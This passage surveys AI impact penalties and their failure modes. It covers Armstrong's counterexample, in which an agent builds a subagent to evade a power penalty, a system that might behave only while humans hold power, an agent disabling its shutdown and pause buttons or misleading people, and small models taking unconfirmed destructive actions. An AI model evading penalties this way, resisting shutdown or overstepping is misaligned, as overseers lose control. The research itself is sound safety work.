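Krakovna rejected the revision in the comments on the final essay. She argued that random auxiliary functions might cover some of what people care about, but the primary reward usually doesn't, or designers wouldn't need a penalty. In her view, the revised version can't avoid side effects even in principle. She also expected the agent to either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ, as the robot above does.

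Krakovna also objected that Turner had tested the new version only in the off-switch gridworld, where the agent still disabled the switch if λ was 0.125 or lower. Each step on the optimal route adds a penalty of about λ, so this threshold would fit a route with about eight steps. The SafeLife results came from the earlier version and don't support the new one.

Turner agreed that the revised penalty would do badly in SafeLife, but said that the conjecture concerns agents that share a world with others. On this view, power-seeking may be the main danger from superintelligent systems. Such a system might realise that breaking vases would get it into trouble, and avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. Krakovna replied that if she cared only about SafeLife's green patterns, she would not be reassured by an agent that destroyed them all without seeking power.

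She proposed a harder test, in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The revised penalty would need to produce the first behaviour, not just switch between the other two as λ changes. Turner was interested in this kind of test, but there appear to be no published results.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 theorem, questioned whether limiting an AI's ability to achieve its goals protects people's ability to achieve theirs when those goals differ. Krakovna shared Shah's concern that the new measure was a poor proxy for power. Shah also asked what it means to optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Apart from collecting immediate reward, pursuing a goal consists largely of getting into a better position to achieve it.

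Turner gave the example of a manager who must make as many paperclips as possible this month without expanding the factory's capacity. Shah asked whether repairing a machine, making people work longer hours or switching to better steel would count as expanding capacity. Turner still thought there was a natural concept to find, but accepted that Shah and others had made good arguments against the equations.

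### Armstrong's counterexample

Armstrong's objection applies even if the designers choose good auxiliary rewards. He first illustrated it with a gridworld containing a long corridor and a blue button. The agent earns a reward of 1 when any robot presses the button. Teleporters line the corridor, and an agent that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

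To discourage this, the designers add an auxiliary reward of Ω for standing on a red button that the agent can reach only by teleporting. If the nearest teleporter is k moves away, the attainable utility is Ωγ^(k+1). At γ = 0.9, this is 0.81Ω from one move away, 0.729Ω from two and 0.656Ω from three. When Ω is large, the penalty makes the agent zigzag along the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, so it never becomes powerful.

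Suppose the agent has materials nearby to build a second robot, a subagent. The agent can build it while staying two moves from a teleporter, so its own attainable utility doesn't change. The agent then does nothing, which never incurs a penalty with a stepwise baseline. The subagent goes straight to a teleporter and teleports to the blue button. The penalty tracks only the first agent's abilities, so it doesn't limit how powerful the subagent can become.

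A powerful helper would normally increase the first agent's abilities, since it could help with the auxiliary goals too. Armstrong's general argument removes this increase. Let b be an action that builds a subagent with the following rule for its first turn: if the first agent starts following the optimal policy for an auxiliary reward function, take yourself apart; otherwise, pursue the primary reward. The argument then goes as follows:

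1. For any auxiliary function Rᵢ, Qᵢ(s, b) is the value of building the subagent and then acting optimally for Rᵢ.
2. If the agent did act optimally for Rᵢ, the subagent would take itself apart and leave the world as if nobody had built it.
3. The agent could then achieve exactly as much as if it had done nothing, so Qᵢ(s, b) = Qᵢ(s, ∅).
4. This is true of every auxiliary function, so every term |Qᵢ(s, b) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| is zero, and so is the penalty.
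5. In reality, the agent doesn't switch to an auxiliary goal. The subagent stays in one piece and pursues the primary reward.

For example, suppose two auxiliary Q-values are 5 and 4 after the no-op. An ordinary helper might raise them to 8 and 7, for a penalty of 6. Armstrong's subagent leaves them at 5 and 4 however powerful it is, so the penalty is 0. The Q-values don't change because they are the values of a course of action that the agent never takes. Adding more auxiliary functions doesn't help, since the same rule applies to all of them.

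The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The subagent can see which policy the first agent is following.
- It can take itself apart without leaving lasting effects.
- Its policy for the primary reward does no better on any auxiliary function than the first agent could by optimising for that function.
- The auxiliary rewards don't directly depend on whether a subagent exists.
- The first agent can build the subagent in a single action, or at least without a penalty on the way.

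Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. The subagent doesn't have to dismantle itself if it can help or hinder the first agent by the right amount. If it could raise an auxiliary value to 8 or lower it to 2, Armstrong expects that some behaviour in between would keep it at 5.

This version also works with the inaction baseline. Most ordinary actions can't control so many attainable utilities so precisely. Armstrong concluded that the agent might therefore have to build a subagent to minimise the penalty, so the penalty would encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

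### Building the subagent

Armstrong considers construction the part of the argument most open to criticism. If the agent first built a general-purpose subagent and then gave it the rule, the subagent would increase the agent's abilities before the rule took effect. So the agent must design the policy first and build the subagent around it. Armstrong has no proof that this is always possible without a penalty, but he expects a superintelligent agent to manage it in most situations because nobody has proved it impossible.

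The definition of attainable utility reduces the penalty for building a helper. It assumes that the agent acts optimally after its next action, so it already includes any helpers that the agent could build later. Suppose the best plan for every auxiliary function starts with the same ten construction steps. Each step then brings the helper only one step closer and raises each Q-value by a factor of 1/γ. At γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.003 per step with AUP's original scale, or 0.03 for all ten. The penalty could be much larger if construction used materials needed for the auxiliary goals. One reader suggested that a general subagent might be harder to build than one for a single auxiliary goal, in which case building it could lower many attainable utilities at once.

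Turner thought the revised penalty would stop the agent from building subagents, because keeping its measured ability low would also prevent it from earning the primary reward. A reply in the comments pointed out that a subagent could cripple the first agent, making all of the first agent's actions equally useless, and then earn the reward itself.

Armstrong also found a way for the agent to build the subagent without triggering the revised penalty, using an idea from a commenter named Ofer. Suppose construction takes ten turns. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent restrains the agent for one turn and then maximises the primary reward. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the subagent starts maximising at once. In both cases the subagent starts maximising on the twelfth turn, so continuing to build is worth no more than pausing. The revised penalty counts only gains over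 pausing, so it is zero on every turn.

### Turner's reply and the comparison with relative reachability

Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open problem in measuring impact. One reply was that the example implicitly gives the agent extra actions, because it can program a subagent with any policy and send it requests. Armstrong agreed, but designers would expect a very capable agent to build and program things.

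Turner also argued that critics had repeatedly announced fatal flaws in AUP that turned out to be fixable design choices, so this one might be fixable too. Armstrong answered that supporters of impact measures had repeatedly announced solutions, and that he had broken them each time. These track records are weak evidence for either side, but Armstrong also had a reason to expect further failures. A subagent is only one way for an agent to restrict its own future actions, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, and any such restriction can lower attainable utility without reducing the agent's real influence on the world.

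Turner basically agreed with this diagnosis and thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution. Nobody seems to have found one since.

Relative reachability is less vulnerable to subagents because it penalizes only lost abilities. It is meant to keep many states within the agent's reach, not to limit the agent's power. With the inaction baseline, Armstrong found that a subagent could usually hide a gain in power but not a loss. The subagent can offset extra abilities by obstructing the first agent, but it can't restore a broken vase by promising to help. With the stepwise baseline, an agent can escape either penalty by building a subagent and then doing nothing.

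Armstrong noted that the two measures have the same formal weakness regarding excess power, and differ in whether the agent's power is meant to be low or high. An AUP penalty that counted only losses would share relative reachability's advantage, but would no longer discourage gains in power. Penalizing changes in the world instead of changes in the agent's abilities would count the subagent's effects as well as the agent's, but Armstrong expected a sufficiently detailed version of this penalty to make the agent do nothing.

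### What training with a reward produces

The conjecture, Turner's inference and Armstrong's counterexample all concern agents that choose the best policy for a given reward function. In 2022, Turner warned that training doesn't generally produce such agents. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to recognise and pick up rubbish without caring about the reward signal. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't treat that as their overriding goal.

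Convergence theorems for reinforcement learning don't remove this gap. They apply when an agent tries every action often enough to find the optimal policy. Turner compared this requirement to making a person try cocaine because it would be rewarding. People can foresee the result and refuse, and a capable agent might likewise avoid experiences that would change its goals.

Turner's claim applies to algorithms like PPO, which trained the SafeLife agents, not to programs that explicitly search for the highest reward. Critics reply that it covers too few of today's systems, and that language models do pursue reward. Turner has since acknowledged that language models already know about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen a desire for it. He now considers this more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce such a desire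 spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude could rewrite its own reward function but almost never did.

In a footnote they added to the 2021 paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, Turner and colleagues state the assumption that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. Without that assumption, a theorem about optimal policies doesn't show that a trained system will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality requirement and shows that power-seeking tendencies can also arise in retargetable decision-making procedures. A procedure is retargetable, roughly, if changing a setting such as the reward function redirects it to different outcomes. As Thorstad points out, it is still a conjecture that this result extends to advanced trained systems.

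Turner's warning weakens both the case that AUP is safe and the case that it is dangerous. A network trained with a power penalty may learn to avoid the kinds of power gain it encountered in training without learning to avoid power in general. It may also never learn to exploit Armstrong's loophole, because nothing in its training rewarded building a subagent. The counterexample proves that a low penalty doesn't guarantee low power, but whether a trained system would exploit this depends on what it learned.

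## Harms that nobody specified

AUP's main attraction is that designers don't have to list the harms an agent should avoid. A robot walks round a vase because breaking it would reduce the robot's own abilities, whether or not anyone thought of vases. The method can go wrong in four ways:

- the harm leaves the agent's abilities unchanged;
- the auxiliary rewards or the agent's sensors don't register the harm;
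- the penalty measures how large a change is, not how bad it is;
- the penalty discourages changes that people would welcome.

### Harm to other people

Suppose a bystander stands on the first square of the robot's path to the door. As in the earlier example, the robot has one auxiliary reward for an intact vase, which is now elsewhere in the room, and one for reaching each of two corners. If the robot knocks the person over without slowing down, the vase is still intact and the robot can still reach both corners. The penalty for this step is 0.04 at λ = 0.67, the same as for a harmless step, so the robot takes the straight path.

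AUP avoided bumping into a person in the Damage gridworld. Its random rewards gave a value to every state, and the world contained little besides the agent and the person, so a collision probably changed how much reward the agent could obtain. In a larger world, the person might make no difference to what the agent can do, or might be in its way. Removing someone who blocks a corridor would raise the agent's attainable utility. Standard AUP penalizes that increase, but a version that penalizes only decreases doesn't.

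Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, point out that AUP, relative reachability and the future-task reward are based only on the agent's own future abilities. In their main gridworld, there is only one key, and agents need it to enter a factory and build a box. If an agent leaves with the key after finishing its own task, the next agent can't start.

Penalizing gains in power doesn't prevent all unspecified harms. A reader of Turner's essays imagined a health assistant whose objective is highest when the patient is dead, because a dead patient can't fall ill. Killing the patient wouldn't give the assistant more power. Turner agreed that such an agent might do bad things, but replied that this was not an existential threat, the kind of catastrophe the essays were about.

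### Harm that the rewards or sensors miss

Random rewards can also fail to protect any one object when there are many possible states. Suppose a room contains a vase and 20 lamps, each with its own switch, and each auxiliary function gives a random reward to each of the roughly 2.1 million combinations of lamps and vase. Breaking the vase rules out half of them, but the best of the remaining million is almost as good as the best of all two million. If travel time doesn't matter, the robot's attainable utility falls by about one part in two million on average. In the earlier example with only 40 states, it fell by 2.4%.

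Krakovna expects heat and air currents to cause the same problem as the gas molecules in Filan's example. Designers could give the agent a coarser view of the world, so that it can't tell one arrangement of air molecules from another. But some things that are hard to perceive matter a great deal. If the agent's sensors can't detect a poisonous gas, it can't tell a room full of the gas from a safe room, and releasing the gas adds nothing to its penalty.

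The same physical event can be harmless or harmful depending on what people want, so better sensors don't always help. On AXRP, Krakovna recalled an example from Stuart Armstrong in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill doesn't matter if the water is ordinary, but it is a loss if the bucket held special water that its owner needed. The agent has to know something about the owner's preferences to tell the two cases apart.

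### Large changes and bad changes

In the chemical plant example from Lindner and colleagues, several reactions make the same product but produce different waste. The AI system's penalty depends on the waste's mass, not its toxicity.

Suppose two reactions both earn a reward of 10, but one releases 1 kilogram of toxic waste and the other releases 5 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram released, the toxic reaction is worth 10 − λ and the clean one 10 − 5λ. The system therefore chooses the toxic reaction for every λ between 0 and 10, and keeps the plant closed for any λ above 10. Without the penalty, it would have been indifferent between the two reactions and might have picked the clean one, so the penalty makes the outcome worse here.

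AUP's auxiliary functions can measure things other than mass. If one of them rewarded clean water downstream, the toxic reaction would have the larger penalty. But that protection would depend on someone having thought of the river beforehand.

### Good side effects

A penalty for all changes also discourages welcome ones, such as free carbon capture at the same plant. Lindner and colleagues accept that very good surprises may be unlikely, but think designers should still take them into account.

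In the 2025 experiment with a person trapped in a water vat, the penalty for lost abilities also stopped the agent from freeing the person almost every time. Counting only losses didn't help, because the agent had to destroy something to rescue the person.

### The dispute over neutrality

All four failures raise the question of whether a penalty can be useful without any information about what people value. Rohin Shah argued that a penalty can hardly be at once objective (independent of human values), safe (ruling out every catastrophic plan) and useful (still letting the agent do something worthwhile). He said he believed this but had not proved it.

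Daniel Filan said on AXRP that changing the weather by accident, as a butterfly might, shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city should. Both change a great deal, and the obvious difference is that people care about the city. Krakovna answered that a useful, value-neutral measure of side effects is "probably not possible".

Turner disagreed, arguing that AUP measures how much an event matters to an agent's ability to reach its goals, and that critics had mistaken it for a measure of how different the world looks. Suppose a person must choose between rotating a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach and ruining the Earth except for what that person needs to survive. The rotation would barely affect what the person can achieve, while ruining the Earth would affect it greatly. Relative reachability still treats the rotation as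 an enormous change, because it rules out every state with the shell in its old position. Turner argued that very large events change an agent's prospects under almost any goal, so random goals would be enough to detect them, and nobody would have to describe human values.

The shell example is less neutral than it seems, because what matters in it depends on the person's own values. A random reward over complete states of the universe would depend on the shell too. Turner instead defined random rewards over what the agent observes, for example by giving each pixel of its camera image a random weight. A yellow patch on a wall then hardly affects attainable utility, because the agent can look at another part of the room. But the agent can look away from a broken vase just as easily, so the penalty may miss that damage too. Random pixel weights also generally did worse than the autoencoder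 in SafeLife.

Turner also argued that AUP partly accounts for human values through people's reactions. If people would switch the robot off for breaking vases, breaking one lowers the robot's attainable utility under most goals. Shah replied that the more the method relies on these reactions, the less neutral it is. Relying on them also protects only what people notice and can act on.

Turner challenged critics to describe a terrible outcome that has a low impact by a neutral measure, and said that nobody had done so. Armstrong's subagent now looks like such a case, at least for AUP's measure. Turner originally listed neutrality among the requirements for a good impact measure, but by July 2020 he no longer endorsed grading measures against that list.

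Krakovna thought that a penalty didn't have to be neutral about human values to be worth having. It could use some human information, as long as it was easier to build than a complete account of those values. On AXRP, she suggested that this information could go into the way the agent represents the world, or into the weights on the options it should preserve. She wasn't certain that this would be easier than learning values in general. She also thought that a separate low-impact term in the reward function would be easier for people to inspect.

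After a long discussion with Shah, Krakovna also worked out that the representation should be the coarsest description of the world that still separates any two situations with different correct rewards. If people care whether there is a vase but not about its colour, the description should record only whether there is a vase, so random rewards defined on it have to concern vases. If it also separates blue vases from green ones, some of the random rewards will concern colour, and the penalty changes. Krakovna concluded that, with the right description, irrelevant detail added later changes neither attainable utility nor a suitably generalised version of reachability.

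To build that description, designers must know which differences matter, which is a large part of what the correct reward function would specify. Turner's argument is therefore more convincing for large changes in power than for everyday harms to vases and bystanders. For everyday harms, designers who use random rewards don't have to rank outcomes, but they still have to decide which ones to distinguish.

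### Reading preferences from an undisturbed room

One way to get this information is to look at how people have left their surroundings. Lindner and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Shah and colleagues that learns which parts of an environment a person cares about, assuming the person has already arranged it to suit them.

Suppose a person has crossed a hall 100 times and the vase in the middle is still whole. Someone who didn't care about the vase might have had a 5% chance of breaking it on each crossing, so the chance of it surviving all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Someone who cared would have walked around it every time. If the robot starts by assigning equal probability to the two possibilities, the intact vase raises the probability that the person cares to more than 99%, without anyone having to mention the vase. Krakovna cited the method as evidence that a penalty can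 include human values without being as hard to build as a full account of them.

The inference depends on people having had the chance to affect the object. A vase delivered that morning would be whole whether or not its owner cared about it, and so would one on a shelf too high for anyone to reach. The robot also needs a fairly good model of what people can do. If it overestimates how easily they could have cleaned a stained carpet, it may conclude that they like the stain.

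### Asking which features may change

An agent can also ask a human overseer which features of the environment it may change. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018 and 2020) in which the agent does this, choosing the most informative questions.

The door robot would ask about the vase, because permission to break it would let the robot take the three-step route. If the owner says no, the robot takes the detour. It would have little reason to ask about a painting that none of its routes touches. Asking handles Armstrong's bucket well, since the owner can say that the water is special.

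The method assumes that the environment is already divided into features and that these include the important ones. A robot with no feature for air quality can't ask whether it may release gas. The method also assumes that the overseer understands the consequences of what they permit. An overseer who lets the robot move a cable may not realize that this will cut off whatever the cable powers.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact penalty could prompt the agent to ask for feedback instead of simply lowering its reward. This would help when the task conflicts with the penalty, as it does for the trapped person, because someone could approve the rescue. It would not help with harms that the penalty does not measure.

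### Counting other agents' welfare

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues address harm to others by adding other agents' prospects to the reward. In their basic version, the acting agent completes its task and then others use the environment. It receives α₁ times its own reward at every step, and on the last step it also receives

γ × α₂ × (expected value of the final state to others).

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent values its own reward and other agents' welfare. The agent needs a probability distribution over value functions, which give the return that others could expect from each final state, but it doesn't need to know the others' identities or possible actions.

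In one experiment, two agents act in the factory gridworld at the same time, so Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add the second agent's reward at every step instead of at the end. Each agent loses 1 point per step. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second can't finish and loses a further 100.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
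|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so it is worthwhile if the first agent gives the second's points a weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. A small weight on others' points is therefore enough to avoid a large harm, provided the agent has an alternative that loses it few points.

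The formula encourages the agent to help others as well as to avoid harming them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also define a version that gives no credit for leaving others better off than they were in the initial state. They compare the versions in a gridworld where several agents take turns playing with a doll, and the first agent can leave it anywhere. With the basic formula, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With a formula based on the worst case, it minimises the doll's distance from the agent furthest away. With the version that gives no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one of the others.

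Heavy weights can produce strange results. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through the second agent's garden. With a weight of 1 on the second agent, the first agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, the first agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too.

Designers also have to make different agents' rewards comparable, because an agent whose rewards are on a larger scale gets more weight. In the basic version, the effect on others enters the acting agent's reward only at the end, which can give it a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting and finishing is always possible, because the negative rewards from delaying forever would then add up to more than any penalty for harming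 others.

The largest gap is the distribution over value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning it by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but don't try it. Without a learned distribution, designers still have to know what bystanders value before the agent can protect it.

### Raising human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and give the agent no task reward. Its only objective is to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. It doesn't try to learn which of these goals they have, because preferences change and are hard to infer.

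Each goal g is an event, such as reaching a certain place, and V(g) is the probability that the person would bring it about if they tried. A person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂(V(g₁)^ζ + V(g₂)^ζ + …).

Values of ζ above 1 favour reliable options. At ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes each with probability 1/2, is worth log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

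V takes account of human error, so more options aren't always better. If a person could achieve a different goal with each of k buttons, the best number of buttons is about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives 19 buttons. With more, the extra mistakes outweigh the extra choice.

To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham add up 1/X for each person, where X is the sum inside the logarithm, and have the agent keep this total low. A person with two reliable options adds 1/2 to the total and a person with only one adds 1, so taking away someone's last real choice raises the total by 1/2. The agent can't offset this by giving more options to another person who already has two or more, because that person adds at most 1/2 and will always add more than zero. To get the agent's reward at each moment, Heitzig and Potham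 raise the total to a power slightly above 1 and make the result negative, which discourages the agent from trading too much of people's power now for power later.

This objective directly accounts for the bystander's injury, because the bystander can achieve fewer goals after the robot knocks them over. It also rewards the agent for increasing what people can do, so it doesn't discourage every good side effect.

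Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in one small gridworld where a locked door blocks a person's way. Each open square was a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step aside, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the gridworld had no vase to break or bystander to harm, so the test provides little evidence about side effects.

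The choice of goals matters as much for this metric as the choice of auxiliary rewards does for AUP. If every pattern of lamps counted as a goal, the metric would, like empowerment, rank a panel of lamp switches above four useful chores. The agent also needs a model of how people behave, including their habits, social norms and mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham find that some of the agent's incentives conflict with the need to correct it. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable its pause button too. It might also mislead people about each other's intentions if that would help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham note that these effects arise only when they raise total human power, and so are unsure whether to call them undesirable. But the reason to build conservative agents is that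 their objective may be wrong. If an agent disables its pause button because of its own estimates of human power, people lose the chance to correct those estimates.

### Small agents and unfamiliar tools

Developers of tool-using language models often take the opposite approach to AUP and label the dangerous actions. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated environment in which every tool has one of four labels:

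- pure, for tools that only compute something;
- read, for tools that look at data without changing it;
- write, for changes that the agent can correct later;
- destructive, for changes that nobody can take back, such as deleting data, sending an email or paying.

The instructions tell the model to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, and a program checks whether it did.

Kovalenko and Redchych trained four small open models on correct examples from an office assistant with 18 tools, then tested them in an online shop with 17 tools that were not in the training examples. Before training, Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks, and training nearly eliminated such calls. The table shows the results for 547 tasks in the shop.

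| Model | Tasks completed before training | After | Unconfirmed destructive calls before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 83% | 7 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13% | 54% | 1 | 45 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 40% | 2 | 6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 8% | 35% | 2 | 39 |

All four models became more capable in the shop and more likely to spend money, cancel orders or issue refunds without asking. The three weaker models completed few tasks before training, so part of the rise in these unapproved actions may come from their doing more overall. That explanation is less convincing for Qwen3-4B, which already completed three quarters of the tasks.

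Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools. The models couldn't see the labels during standard training. When Kovalenko and Redchych wrote the labels into the tool descriptions and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples, Qwen3-4B's unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19. Further training with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of good and bad actions to teach a model to favour the good one, reduced them to 5. But this model's task completion rate was 16.6 percentage points lower than that of a model given the same amount of further training on good examples alone.

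The shop's designers had labelled every tool correctly, so the failure was in applying a complete list to new cases. The labels also leave a gap for reads, which by definition change nothing and are subject only to a rule against repeating them needlessly.

### Reads that remove options

Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, studied reads that cause harm. Earlier tests of side effects in tool use concentrate on actions that change something, and Zhang notes that they count a read as a wasted call at most. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, covers mistakes such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. Across 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and 11 models, it found violations in 15.2% of runs, rising to 38.8% when the request was ambiguous.

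Zhang used a time-travel rule to give reading a downside. The agent may read records and then travel back once to change the past, but its changes can't contradict any record it has read. In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that people forget to load onto the van 70% of the time. The agent can go back and load it. If it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head still in the hall. In that case the agent can't load it, so looking at the photo lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

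Zhang wrote 60 such stories with the help of a language model and calculated the best policy for each. In 30 of them, the agent should leave a certain record, the trap, unread. In the other 30, it has to read a key record to do as well as possible, so an agent can't succeed by refusing to read. Five models played 20,520 episodes in total. The table gives results for the stories with a trap, where the best policy would have succeeded 91% of the time.

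| Model | Read the trap | Read it when notes named what each record locks | Success | Success with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 0% | 89% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 4% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 12% | 76% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 81% | 45% | 39% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when they lost nothing by reading. They also seem to have understood the rule, but they didn't apply it before reading. After reading a trap, Haiku and Luna almost never tried to make the change they had just blocked, and when Sonnet tried, it nearly always said that the attempt would fail.

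One general sentence warning that reading can make some changes impossible cut these three models' trap reads by a third to a half. Attaching the same reminder to every record reduced trap reads to between 1% and 6%, although it didn't name the dangerous record. Zhang suggests that warnings may therefore work better in each tool's description than in general instructions, but didn't test this on real tools. The stories are artificial, and real records seldom come with an explicit statement of what reading them will prevent.

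A penalty based on attainable utility could catch this harm without anyone labelling reads as dangerous. Suppose one auxiliary function gives 1 if the dragon head ends up on the van. Before looking at the photo, the agent can guarantee this outcome, so its attainable utility is 1. Afterwards, its attainable utility averages 0.3, so the penalty for the read is based on a loss of 0.7. For this to work, the agent would need an auxiliary function that depends on the dragon head, and it would have to predict the effect of the read before looking. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet often failed to use that prediction, even when given the rule.
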